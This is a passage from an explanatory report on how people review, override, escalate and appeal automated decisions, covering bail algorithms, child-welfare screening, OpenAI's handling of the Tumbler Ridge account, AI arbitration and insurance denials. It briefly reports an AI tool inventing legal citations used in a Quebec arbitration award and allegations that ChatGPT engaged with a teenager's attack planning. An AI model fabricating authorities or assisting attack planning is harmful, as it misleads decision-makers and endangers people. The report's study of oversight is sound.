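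These are older statistical models, simpler than the systems that now review text and images, but agencies still use them. Grimon and Mills report that more agencies have adopted such tools since their trial, and that versions are in use in Colorado, Pennsylvania and California. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey that found 26 US states had at least considered predictive tools in child welfare. Some states have held back because of concerns about bias.

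### Judges who override a bail recommendation

The Colorado teams made good use of information that the model lacked. Most of the judges studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) also had extra information, but it made their decisions worse.

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, between October 2016 and March 2020. A simple points system scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being rearrested before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judge saw the recommendation in a short report that also contained facts the system did not use, such as the defendant's address and any signs of mental illness. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

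It is hard to measure whether those overrides were right, because only defendants whom a judge released could miss a court date or commit a crime outside jail. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases show roughly how that whole group would behave. The researchers extrapolated from these judges to estimate how many released defendants would have offended or missed court if the algorithm had made every decision.

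A judge may also override the algorithm because they prefer to release more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they compared those releases with the 80% whom the algorithm scored as least risky.

When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it did, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, overriding raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

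The better judges were hard to tell from the others. They had similar experience, demographics and political affiliations, and they overrode about as often and for defendants with similar records. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but that was the only clear difference in background. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to identify individuals reliably, so a court could not have used them to decide which judges to leave free to override.

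The judges differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. To isolate this, the researchers trained a second algorithm to imitate judges' release decisions using only the information available to the first. The better judges outperformed the imitation of them, so the extra information was helping them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors that court staff had noted in the report. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges attached more to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant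 could afford bail. This part of the evidence is only suggestive, because the study did not create the differences between judges that it tries to explain.

### Alerts that dispatchers did not act on

Ignoring an alert is also an override, even though it requires no action. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial that ran in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. A model analysed emergency calls and estimated, second by second, whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. When it flagged a suspected arrest, the system showed the dispatcher an alert in a random half of calls and recorded the alert without showing it in the rest.

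The main analysis covered 654 calls on which the model had correctly detected an arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. They were no faster with the alert either. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference, so they could have missed a small benefit. Still, dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests despite seeing a correct alert.

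The model detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, but 82% of the alerts in the group that saw them were false, so a dispatcher who ignored one was usually right. Whether ignoring them was a good idea depends on how the harm of missing an arrest compares with the harm of sending an ambulance unnecessarily. If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both halves of the trial, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens. That is about 28 ambulances for each extra arrest, and a 2.7% increase in the total number sent. Most people would probably accept that increase for a chance to save a life, unless it left too few ambulances for other emergencies.

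The trial doesn't show why dispatchers ignored the alerts. Blomberg and colleagues say in hindsight that they should have taught dispatchers more about the tool, and they want fewer false alerts. The teaching could include the calculation of harms above. Dispatchers who know only that most alerts are false have a reason to dismiss them, but knowing how much harm a missed arrest does would give them a reason to check.

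### Good and bad reasons to override

A reviewer needs strong evidence to justify overriding an accurate model. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, the odds that it is right about any one case start at 19 to 1. An override is more likely right than wrong only if the fact behind it is more than 19 times as common among the model's errors as among its correct decisions. A fact that is only twice as common raises the chance of error from 5% to about 10%. Many true and relevant facts are no stronger than that, which helps explain how a conscientious judge can make decisions worse by overriding. Weaker evidence is enough when a missed error does more harm than a false override. If it does five times as much harm, the fact needs to be only about four times as common among the errors.

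A fact that the model never received can be strong enough to settle a case whatever the score. In the Colorado county, a family with no history gets a low score even if a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, in which case the law requires an investigation. A family with a long history gets a high score even if the new complaint doesn't describe anything that legally counts as abuse. An out-of-state address was also missing from the bail algorithm, but it barely predicted misconduct, so a fact's absence from the model is not enough to justify an override.

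If the model did receive the fact, the reviewer risks counting it twice, as the radiologists did with their X-rays. To avoid this, reviewers need to know the model's inputs. Workers in Colorado knew their score was based on history alone, and Grimon and Mills suspect that this clear division of labour is one reason the tool worked. In Allegheny, the screen showed a score without the values behind it, so workers had to go back to the records to check it.

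A known fault justifies overriding a whole class of outputs. Once staff learn that a query returns zeros for families with a history, they can learn little from a low score until someone repairs the query. The same applies to the Reddit filter that removed "entrenched" because it contained "tren". General distrust of the model and a dramatic recent case involving somebody else are much weaker reasons to override, because they apply equally to the model's right and wrong decisions.

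Rules can also change after developers train a model. If a platform decides to permit a kind of post it used to ban, its classifier will keep flagging such posts until someone updates it, and moderators should override it every time. These overrides are easy to justify and fairly easy to check, but they waste reviewers' time if they continue for long. After ten identical corrections, the platform has reason to fix the model or stop acting on that kind of output.

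### When only overrides need a reason

Like correcting a label, overriding a decision often takes more work than agreeing with it, because it requires a reason or a supervisor's consent. This changes when it is worth a reviewer's while to disagree. Take a reviewer who believes that the model has a probability *p* of being wrong and who cares equally about both kinds of error. With no extra work, they should override when *p* is above 50%. If the paperwork is as unwelcome to the reviewer as a share *h* of an error, they will override only when

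*p* > (1 − *p*) + *h*, or *p* > (1 + *h*) / 2.

If *h* is 0.2, the threshold rises to 60%. If managers also hold the reviewer fully responsible for a bad override but only half responsible for approving the model's error, the reviewer compares *p* / 2 with (1 − *p*) + *h*, and the threshold rises to 80%. A reviewer may therefore rationally approve a decision that they think is probably wrong.

Evidence from bail decisions suggests that blame affects whether people follow recommendations. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a period in Kentucky when judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations of lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in the bank's own account, *Who decides?*, notes that decisions changed even where the risk prediction did not. Albright's explanation is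 that mistakes have less serious consequences for judges when a recommendation lets them share responsibility.

Public scrutiny can have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra agreement brought little benefit.

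The child-welfare studies fit this pattern. In Allegheny, where closing a flagged case requires consent, the investigation rate for cases that met the threshold rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. In the Colorado county, where teams needed no consent, the investigation rate for high-scoring cases didn't rise. But the two counties also differ in their staff, caseloads and whether people decide in groups, so the studies can't isolate the effect of the paperwork.

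Discouraging overrides can reduce errors. In the opening example, the reviewer makes 30 good overrides and 38 bad ones. If asking for a reason prevents 8 of the good ones and 19 of the bad ones, 47 errors remain, fewer than the original 58 or the 50 with no review. If it prevents 20 good ones and 10 bad ones, 68 errors remain. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the extra step helps only when more than half of the overrides it prevents would have been wrong. Having to write a reason may deter overrides based on hunches, but it may also deter good ones near the end of a busy shift.

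Allegheny asks for approval when a mistaken override could leave a child in danger, but not when it would lead to an unnecessary investigation. That makes sense if the first mistake is much worse, but the burden falls on families who are investigated because nobody wanted to override the score. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, 56% of the reports investigated after the tool was introduced did not lead to services.

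Where there is no such difference in costs, reviewers could give a reason for either verdict, as with labels, and a supervisor could check a random sample of both. Checking only overrides catches the 38 bad ones in the example but misses the 20 model errors that the reviewer approved. Requiring a reason only for overrides also makes the agreement rate hard to interpret, since a reviewer who approves an output may agree with it or may just lack the time to fill in the form.

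## Escalating a case

A reviewer escalates a case when they think someone else should decide it, whether or not the model was right. This differs from overriding, in which the reviewer replaces a model's decision that they think is wrong. One case can call for both, as when a moderator restores a post that a classifier wrongly removed and also asks the policy team to clarify the rule.

Whether to escalate a case depends on how much better the recipient would handle it. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of getting a case wrong, a specialist has a 10% chance, and an error costs $10. Escalating saves $2 on average, which is worthwhile if the specialist's time and the delay cost less. If the reviewer has a 45% chance of error and the specialist 42%, escalating saves only $0.30. Uncertainty therefore justifies escalation only if the recipient knows more, can find out more, or has powers the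 reviewer lacks.

### What an escalation needs

Reviewers first need a rule for which cases to escalate. "Escalate anything worrying" leaves each reviewer to guess what counts as worrying. "Escalate any threat that names a person or place" is easy to apply but misses threats that name neither. An organisation can combine a few fixed conditions with permission to escalate other cases, as long as reviewers believe they won't get into trouble for using it.

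The right recipient depends on what the reviewer is missing. A gap in the policy should go to whoever writes the policy, and a possible danger to life should go to someone who can send help.

The recipient also needs a deadline, and everyone needs to know what happens to the case in the meantime. If a classifier has left a threatening post up and nobody answers the escalation, the post stays up, just as it would if the reviewer had approved the model's decision.

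An escalated case should include the evidence, the model output and a note on what the reviewer could not settle. Without that note, the recipient has to start again. The reviewer's opinion is useful too, but it can sway the recipient just as a model output can sway a reviewer, so it may be better to show it after the recipient has formed a view.

Someone has to answer for the outcome of an escalated case. If a reviewer recommends action and a manager declines, the record should name the manager and give the reason. Otherwise each can later believe the other made the decision.

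Reviewers can escalate too many cases or too few. Escalating too many is easy to notice, because specialists' queues fill up with cases the reviewers could have settled. It is harder to notice when reviewers escalate too few, because a closed case looks the same whether or not it needed a specialist, so the organisation has to ask specialists to recheck a random sample of closed cases. It should also follow escalated cases to their final outcome, since a reviewer who escalates every hard case will have a misleadingly high catch rate on the rest.

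### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. She also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

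O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. After the automated system detected the account, human reviewers had to decide whether it broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to law enforcement. They found a violation, but OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

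Some OpenAI employees had wanted the company to do more. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) first reported their concerns, and TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) describes a staff debate about contacting Canadian police.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public.

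By the time of the letter, OpenAI had already changed its referral criteria. Under the new criteria, OpenAI accepts that a user may pose an imminent risk without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds.

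OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, so the figure doesn't show how many were justified.

### The lawsuits

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that another 30 people who were present at the shooting sued on 2 September. British Columbia filed its own suit later that month, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

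The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about who made the decision. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the global affairs team, which Chris Lehane leads and which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who oversees the investigators, told NPR that Lehane had no part in the decision and that public relations did not influence it. An amended complaint of 8 December alleges that the company rejected the recommendation twice, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*.

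Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police, but OpenAI denies that the law required it to. A psychotherapist may have a special duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, but OpenAI argues that it has no such duty (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). It also argues that the cases belong in British Columbia's courts (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

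On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of the chat logs, which OpenAI had tried to keep sealed, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The court has not ruled on whether OpenAI is liable, and EconoTimes reports that a hearing on the company's motion to dismiss is set for 11 February 2027.

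### Judgement, threshold and authority

OpenAI says the case fell below its threshold. The company would refer the same account today, which suggests the rule mattered more than how carefully anyone read the chats. The plaintiffs say the investigators judged the threat correctly and someone with more authority overruled them. Both versions could be partly true, because "credible" and "imminent" are separate tests. Investigators could have found a credible threat in chats that gave no sign of an attack coming soon.

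The automated system flagged the account, and the reviewers agreed that it broke the rules. They did not trust the model too much in either version, so better training in spotting its errors would not have helped.

The remedy depends on which version is more accurate. If the threshold was too high, OpenAI has already addressed this by changing its criteria. If the investigators lacked authority, new criteria may achieve little, because the same managers could still refuse referrals. Investigators would then need the power to make referrals themselves, or at least a written reason for each refusal. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, made a broader criticism. He told NPR that the people who look at the safety systems also make money from them, and he criticised the lack of independent regulation.

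### How high the threshold should be

O'Leary's letter gives privacy as a reason for caution. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and many of them write about violence because they are angry, frightened by their own thoughts or working on a novel. A mistaken referral can bring armed police to the home of someone who was never going to hurt anybody. If people learn that a chatbot may report them, some who need help may stop describing what they feel. Needless referrals also take police time away from other threats.

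On the other side, a mass shooting does vastly more harm than an unnecessary police visit. A rule that requires signs of an imminent attack can also take effect too late, or never. In this case, eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. Police may be able to find out things a company can't, such as whether the person has access to guns. A ban doesn't make anyone less dangerous and may only move their conversations somewhere the company isn't looking, as it did here.

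The two sides are partly arguing about numbers. Let *p* be the chance that a user will attack someone and *s* the chance that a referral would prevent it. If an attack does harm *H* and a needless referral does harm *F*, a referral is worthwhile when

*p* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

Suppose an attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless referral, and police would prevent one attack in five if told. A referral is then worthwhile whenever *p*, the probability of an attack, is above about 0.5%. On these invented figures, a company that waits until an attack is likely waits much too long.

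But attackers are very rare. If ten of 100 million users are planning an attack, a review process that finds nine of them and wrongly refers one in 100,000 of the other users makes about 1,000 needless referrals. Slightly under 1% of its referrals are right, which is above the 0.5% needed to justify them. If a lower threshold would find the tenth attacker but add 9,000 needless referrals, only about 0.01% of the extra referrals would be right, which is far too few. The extra work could also make police slower to act on the first nine, which would reduce *s* for everyone.

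How many reports a recipient can handle depends on how it is set up. OpenAI sent 126,597 child-safety reports, about 700 a day, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between January and June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and the centre exists to receive such reports. A similar body for threats of violence might make a lower reporting threshold workable, but its job would be harder because its staff would have to predict what someone will do, whereas an abusive image can often be recognised on sight.

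### Judging a referral by its outcome

The shooting is some evidence that OpenAI's threshold was too high, but a single case can't show by how much. People know about this account because of what its owner did, and they don't hear about accounts with similar chats whose owners harmed nobody. To judge the threshold, one would need to know how many accounts looked like this one to reviewers in June 2025 and how many of their owners went on to attack someone. OpenAI should clearly have called the police if this was one of five such accounts, but its decision is much easier to defend if it was one of 50,000.

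The published chats also make the danger look more obvious than it may have been. EconoTimes reports that, according to the amended complaint, ChatGPT's last message came on the day of the shooting, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". The people who reviewed the first account eight months earlier could not have seen it. A fair assessment of their work would use only the chats they had, ideally mixed with chats from other flagged accounts and given to experts who don't know which user became violent.

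The same caution applies to good outcomes. If police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or there may have been no danger. Nobody knows whether a police visit in 2025 would have stopped this attack.

### When recipients stop responding

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts as they become more numerous. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians whose software reminded them about recommended care. About a third of the reminders repeated one for the same patient within the same year. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a visit, and by another 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats.

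The clinicians did not accept fewer reminders when they had more patients, and their response to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. This suggests that the problem was too many reminders at once, and too many with nothing new in them, more than a gradual loss of interest. But the study was observational, and patients with complicated conditions trigger more reminders, some of which a doctor may have good reasons not to follow.

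Ignoring alerts can also be reasonable when most of them are false, as with the cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen. Sending fewer alerts would reduce fatigue, but it would not give people a reason to trust the rest unless those were also more accurate.

If four moderators report the same user, the specialist who receives the escalations should get one case with four pieces of evidence instead of four separate alerts. When a case comes back, a note on what has changed gives the specialist a reason to look again. Specialists can also tell reviewers which escalations were useful, so reviewers learn what to send.

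### Predicting where moderators will disagree

Reviewers can't always tell which of their decisions colleagues would dispute. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool designed to predict this for Reddit moderators. It recommends some cases for panel review, and the moderator decides whether to send them. A panel case stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and the majority decides. Moderators can't see others' votes until they have cast their own.

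Moderation logs usually contain only one decision per comment, so a model can't learn from them directly which comments divide a team. Venire's model learns how each moderator tends to decide instead. It takes a comment and a moderator's identity, predicts that person's decision, and repeats this for other members of the team. If a share *m* of them would remove the comment, the chance that two randomly chosen moderators disagree is about

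2 × *m* × (1 − *m*).

That is 50% when the team is evenly split and 18% when nine in ten agree.

The researchers tested the idea in a simulation, using part of a set of 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. They used one randomly chosen rating as the first decision. For cases that went to a panel, they added a second rating, and a third if the first two differed. They checked how often the result matched the majority of all five ratings.

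The best method was to escalate the cases in which the first decision was furthest from the predicted view of the group. It came close to the consistency of sending every case to a panel, with just over 30% of cases going to one. In a more realistic test, where paid workers applied an actual Reddit rule against rudeness, about 60% of cases had to go to a panel to come as close.

Choosing cases by predicted disagreement alone did not make decisions more consistent in the first test, because a panel helps more when most people agree and the first reviewer may be the exception. If five people split three to two, a randomly chosen one has a 60% chance of siding with the majority, and a panel of three has a 70% chance. If they split four to one, a panel raises the chance from 80% to 100%. The most divisive cases are still worth finding, because they show which rules need clarifying.

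The model was only moderately good at predicting disagreement. On the toxicity ratings, it was right 70% of the time when it did not know who had rated a comment. Always predicting broad agreement would have done equally well, although the model's scores gave some indication of which comments were more divisive. On the rudeness rule, the model and the human raters were each right 62% of the time. All these tests treat the majority as correct, so they measure consistency rather than accuracy.

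Six moderators then tried Venire on real comments while pretending to be new to the team. They mostly started panels when they were unsure, or when the model predicted that others would disagree with them. Four also treated a prediction that matched their own decision as a reason not to start one. This saves colleagues' time, but when a moderator and the model make the same mistake, the match will reassure the moderator and nobody else will see the case.

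In earlier interviews, two moderators doubted that their colleagues would recognise their own questionable decisions, and one of them suggested making panels compulsory when the model recommends them. Others worried about extra work from false flags and about delay. One said that if a panel takes three days to answer, the post no longer matters. Another proposed letting the first decision take effect immediately and using the panel to hear appeals.

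## Reviewing a decision that someone disputes

People who dispute a decision often have information the model didn't have. The Instagram user whose breast cancer post Facebook removed knew what the image was for, and a driver accused of lending out an account knows who was driving.

To use that knowledge, people need to know why the decision went against them. A user who knows that a classifier detected nudity can point to the health exception, instead of guessing how to answer a notice that the post "broke our rules." After the review, the reviewer should give reasons that respond to what the person said, because anyone could write "we have reviewed your case and our decision stands" without opening the file.

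New evidence makes it harder to tell whether the first decision was a mistake. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a scan because the doctor's form leaves out the symptoms, then approves it once the doctor sends them. The patient should have had the scan, but the refusal may have been correct on the information the insurer had. A better form would prevent the next such refusal, which a better model might not do. An organisation can learn from its disputes which of the two to improve only if reviewers record whether they changed a decision because of an error in it or because of new evidence.

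### A fresh decision or a check for errors

A reviewer who makes a fresh decision judges the whole case from the evidence, including anything new, and gives the first decision no weight. Lawyers call this *de novo* review. A reviewer who checks for errors starts from the first decision and changes it only after finding a fault, such as a misread date or the use of a rule that doesn't apply.

Which of them leaves fewer mistakes depends on how many of the disputed decisions were wrong. If that share is *e*, and the reviewer has a catch rate *c* and a false override rate *f*, the share still wrong after an error check is

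*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

After a fresh decision, it is just the reviewer's own error rate, *r*. A fresh decision is therefore more accurate when

*e* > (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *c* − *f*).

Take a reviewer who gets 12% of cases wrong when starting afresh, and who catches half of the errors and wrongly overrides 3% of correct decisions when checking. The break-even point is about 19%. If 30% of the disputed decisions are wrong, checking leaves 17% wrong and fresh decisions leave 12%. If only 10% are wrong, checking leaves about 8%, and starting again would make things worse. (The formula treats *r* as fixed, although a reviewer will probably make more mistakes on hard cases.)

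The first human review of a disputed automated decision should arguably consider the case afresh, because people who appeal have often been treated wrongly, the model usually had less information than the reviewer can get, and nobody has yet heard the person's side. The reviewer should also read the evidence before seeing the model's output, to avoid anchoring on that output. Later appeals can be narrower, since earlier ones should have removed many of the errors. A narrow check also suits disputes about a single point, such as whether the system matched the right person, and disputes that both sides agreed to let a third party settle permanently.

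Arbitration belongs to that last group. The parties agree that a neutral person, the arbitrator, will settle their dispute with a binding award, and courts check the award only for a few serious defects. In the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), an arbitrator had dismissed a care provider's claim for about $1.2 million from a public health body in August 2025 because it came too late. The judge could consider only whether the award had one of the defects listed in Quebec's code, such as a failure to follow the arbitration procedure, and not whether the dismissal was correct or even reasonable.

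The judge annulled the award on 22 April 2026. The arbitrator had relied on an academic article, three court decisions and an earlier award, none of which existed. An AI tool had apparently invented them, and they were the award's only legal authority, according to Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the case as apparently the first in which a state court has set aside an award drafted by AI. The annulment didn't settle whether the health body owed the money.

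American courts may be less willing to step in. Federal law lets them overturn an award if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, engaged in misconduct or showed bias. The law professor David Horton doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). In an early test case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the case. A federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, so whether such use of AI is grounds for overturning an award remains open. Because courts check so little afterwards, arbitrators themselves have to provide most of the protection against a bad AI draft.

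### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider of arbitration, opened its AI arbitrator to users on 3 November 2025. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the AI arbitrator handles two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses. Claims can be for up to $25,000, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), and the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its earlier construction awards.

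That article and the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describe the process:

1. Both parties agree to use the system. If either refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. The parties upload their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarises these, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The AAA assigns a human arbitrator, to whom the parties can object.
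4. The system writes a summary of the whole case, including a timeline, and the parties comment on it.
5. The arbitrator edits the system's account of the key issues. The system then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
6. The system drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews it, revises it where necessary, and issues it.

The parties' check on the summaries is valuable because they know the case better than any outside reviewer could, and each has a reason to object if the system leaves out a point that helps their side. But they never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award, so only the arbitrator can notice if the system summarises a contract correctly and then misapplies it.

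The arbitrator is supposed to be the original decision-maker, since no person has ruled on the dispute before, but in practice much of the work is review. Omer Er, a lawyer who contributed to Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (2026), believes the difficulty shifts from deciding afresh to critically assessing a machine's reasoning. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators could end up validating conclusions after the fact. Two other lawyers predict in Law360 (2025) that challenges to these awards will focus partly on whether the arbitrator exercised independent judgment. A record of what the arbitrator read and changed would help show that they did, since a signature can't prove it.

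### Whether checking uses up the savings

The AAA advertises that the system delivers awards 20% to 25% sooner and at 35% to 45% lower cost than ordinary documents-only cases. These figures come from early testing, and the AAA was quoting them before the system had decided any cases. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued its first award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The AAA's account of the system doesn't give the number of cases decided or the share of drafts that arbitrators changed.

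The AAA's figures for time savings also don't quite match. It projects that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026). That is a reduction of 50% at the low end of the ranges and 40% at the high end, about twice what the AAA advertises.

Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath, two other lawyers in the Mealey's International Arbitration Report discussion, raise a more basic objection. They argue that an arbitrator who relies on the draft without independently examining the evidence is more likely to make a mistake, but one who does examine the evidence may save no time.

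How much this matters depends on where arbitrators spend their time. Suppose an ordinary case takes ten hours, six to read the evidence and decide, and four to write the award. If the system writes the draft and the arbitrator still does all the reading, plus an hour of checking, the case takes seven hours and the saving is 30%. If writing takes only two of the ten hours, the saving is 10%. An arbitrator who wanted to save 40% in the first case would have to cut an hour from the reading. So thorough checking need not use up all the savings, but it probably limits them to the time spent on writing and organising. (The parties may also save on their own lawyers, which this leaves out.)

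Some useful checks are quick. Anyone who looked up the five authorities in the Quebec award would have found the problem within an hour.

The Resolution Simulator, which the AAA announced in March 2026, could make the arbitrator's job harder. It lets one side see how the system might decide a case on that side's submissions alone, to help people judge whether a claim is worth bringing. But a party could also rewrite its argument until the model agreed with it, then file that version. The arbitrator would then receive a draft from a model on which one party had already tested its argument. Two of the lawyers in the Mealey's discussion expect parties to do something similar with imitation models, which would favour whoever has the best tools.

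California has considered a stricter approach. According to the California State Assembly, SB 574 generally prohibits arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI, and the AAA opposed the bill. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* reports that this provision was still in the bill when it was close to enactment. The bill also restricts lawyers' use of AI, and the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists such restrictions among the measures signed on 30 September, which suggests that the bill became law. It is unclear whether an arbitrator who edits and signs an AI draft has delegated part of the decision. If the system's analysis of the issues counts as part of the decision, the bill could prohibit the AAA's process in California.

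### Complaints about content moderation

The parties to a dispute choose the AI arbitrator in advance, whereas social media users mostly find out that a model has assessed their post when it disappears. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms of every size must tell users why they restricted a post or an account and whether they used automation to do it. Users then have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Small companies are exempt from the Act's rules on complaints and outside dispute bodies.

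A platform can remove the post automatically, but Article 20 requires it to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The article doesn't specify how much the staff must do. A platform could have a model propose an answer to each complaint and a moderator approve it. Whether that satisfied the rule would depend on how carefully the moderator reviewed each answer.

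Users who lose a complaint to the platform, or who don't want to complain there first, can take the case to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The platform pays most of the cost, and users pay little or nothing. The platform must engage in good faith but doesn't have to follow the body's decision.

Platforms and dispute bodies both reverse many disputed decisions. According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and the platforms reversed almost 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies handled more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

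One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, reported a higher rate in September 2025, having ruled against the platform in more than three quarters of about 1,500 decisions. But that total includes cases that the user won by default because the platform didn't hand over the post. Those cases are evidence of poor cooperation by platforms, though nobody judged whether the original moderation was right.

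### Doctors who sign in bulk

In American health insurance, a doctor often has to approve a refusal that software has suggested. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software picked out claims where the treatment didn't match the diagnoses on an approved list, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches.

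Cigna disputed the report, describing the software as simple sorting technology, not AI, and pointing out that it reviewed claims only after patients had been treated. The timing answers the charge that the software kept people from getting care, but patients may still have to pay the bill. Neither point explains what a doctor could contribute in 1.2 seconds, which isn't long enough to open a medical file.

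Several states have since passed laws on who may refuse a claim. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make decisions about medical necessity. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making such refusals, even in part. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, is the most clearly aimed at bulk signing. It requires the insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

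These laws make it harder to defend signing 50 refusals in a batch, but a regulator would still have to find out how the doctors worked. ProPublica got its figures from internal company records. Insurers could publish how long doctors spend on each refusal, and a median of a few seconds would be hard to explain under Arizona's law. A longer median would be weaker evidence, since a doctor can leave a file open without reading it.

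Patients who appeal an insurer's refusal to approve treatment often win. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans for people covered by Medicare, the US public programme mainly for those over 65. In 2023, insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance under these plans. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and that insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of those appealed.

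### Reading an overturn rate

Reversals on appeal show errors only among the refusals that were appealed, so they don't establish that about 82% of all refusals were wrong. A class action brought against UnitedHealth in November 2023 relies on a similar inference. It alleges that a model used to predict how long patients need care after leaving hospital has a 90% error rate, on the grounds that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed. But the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, the reversals show errors in about 0.18% of all refusals. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the model to decide coverage.

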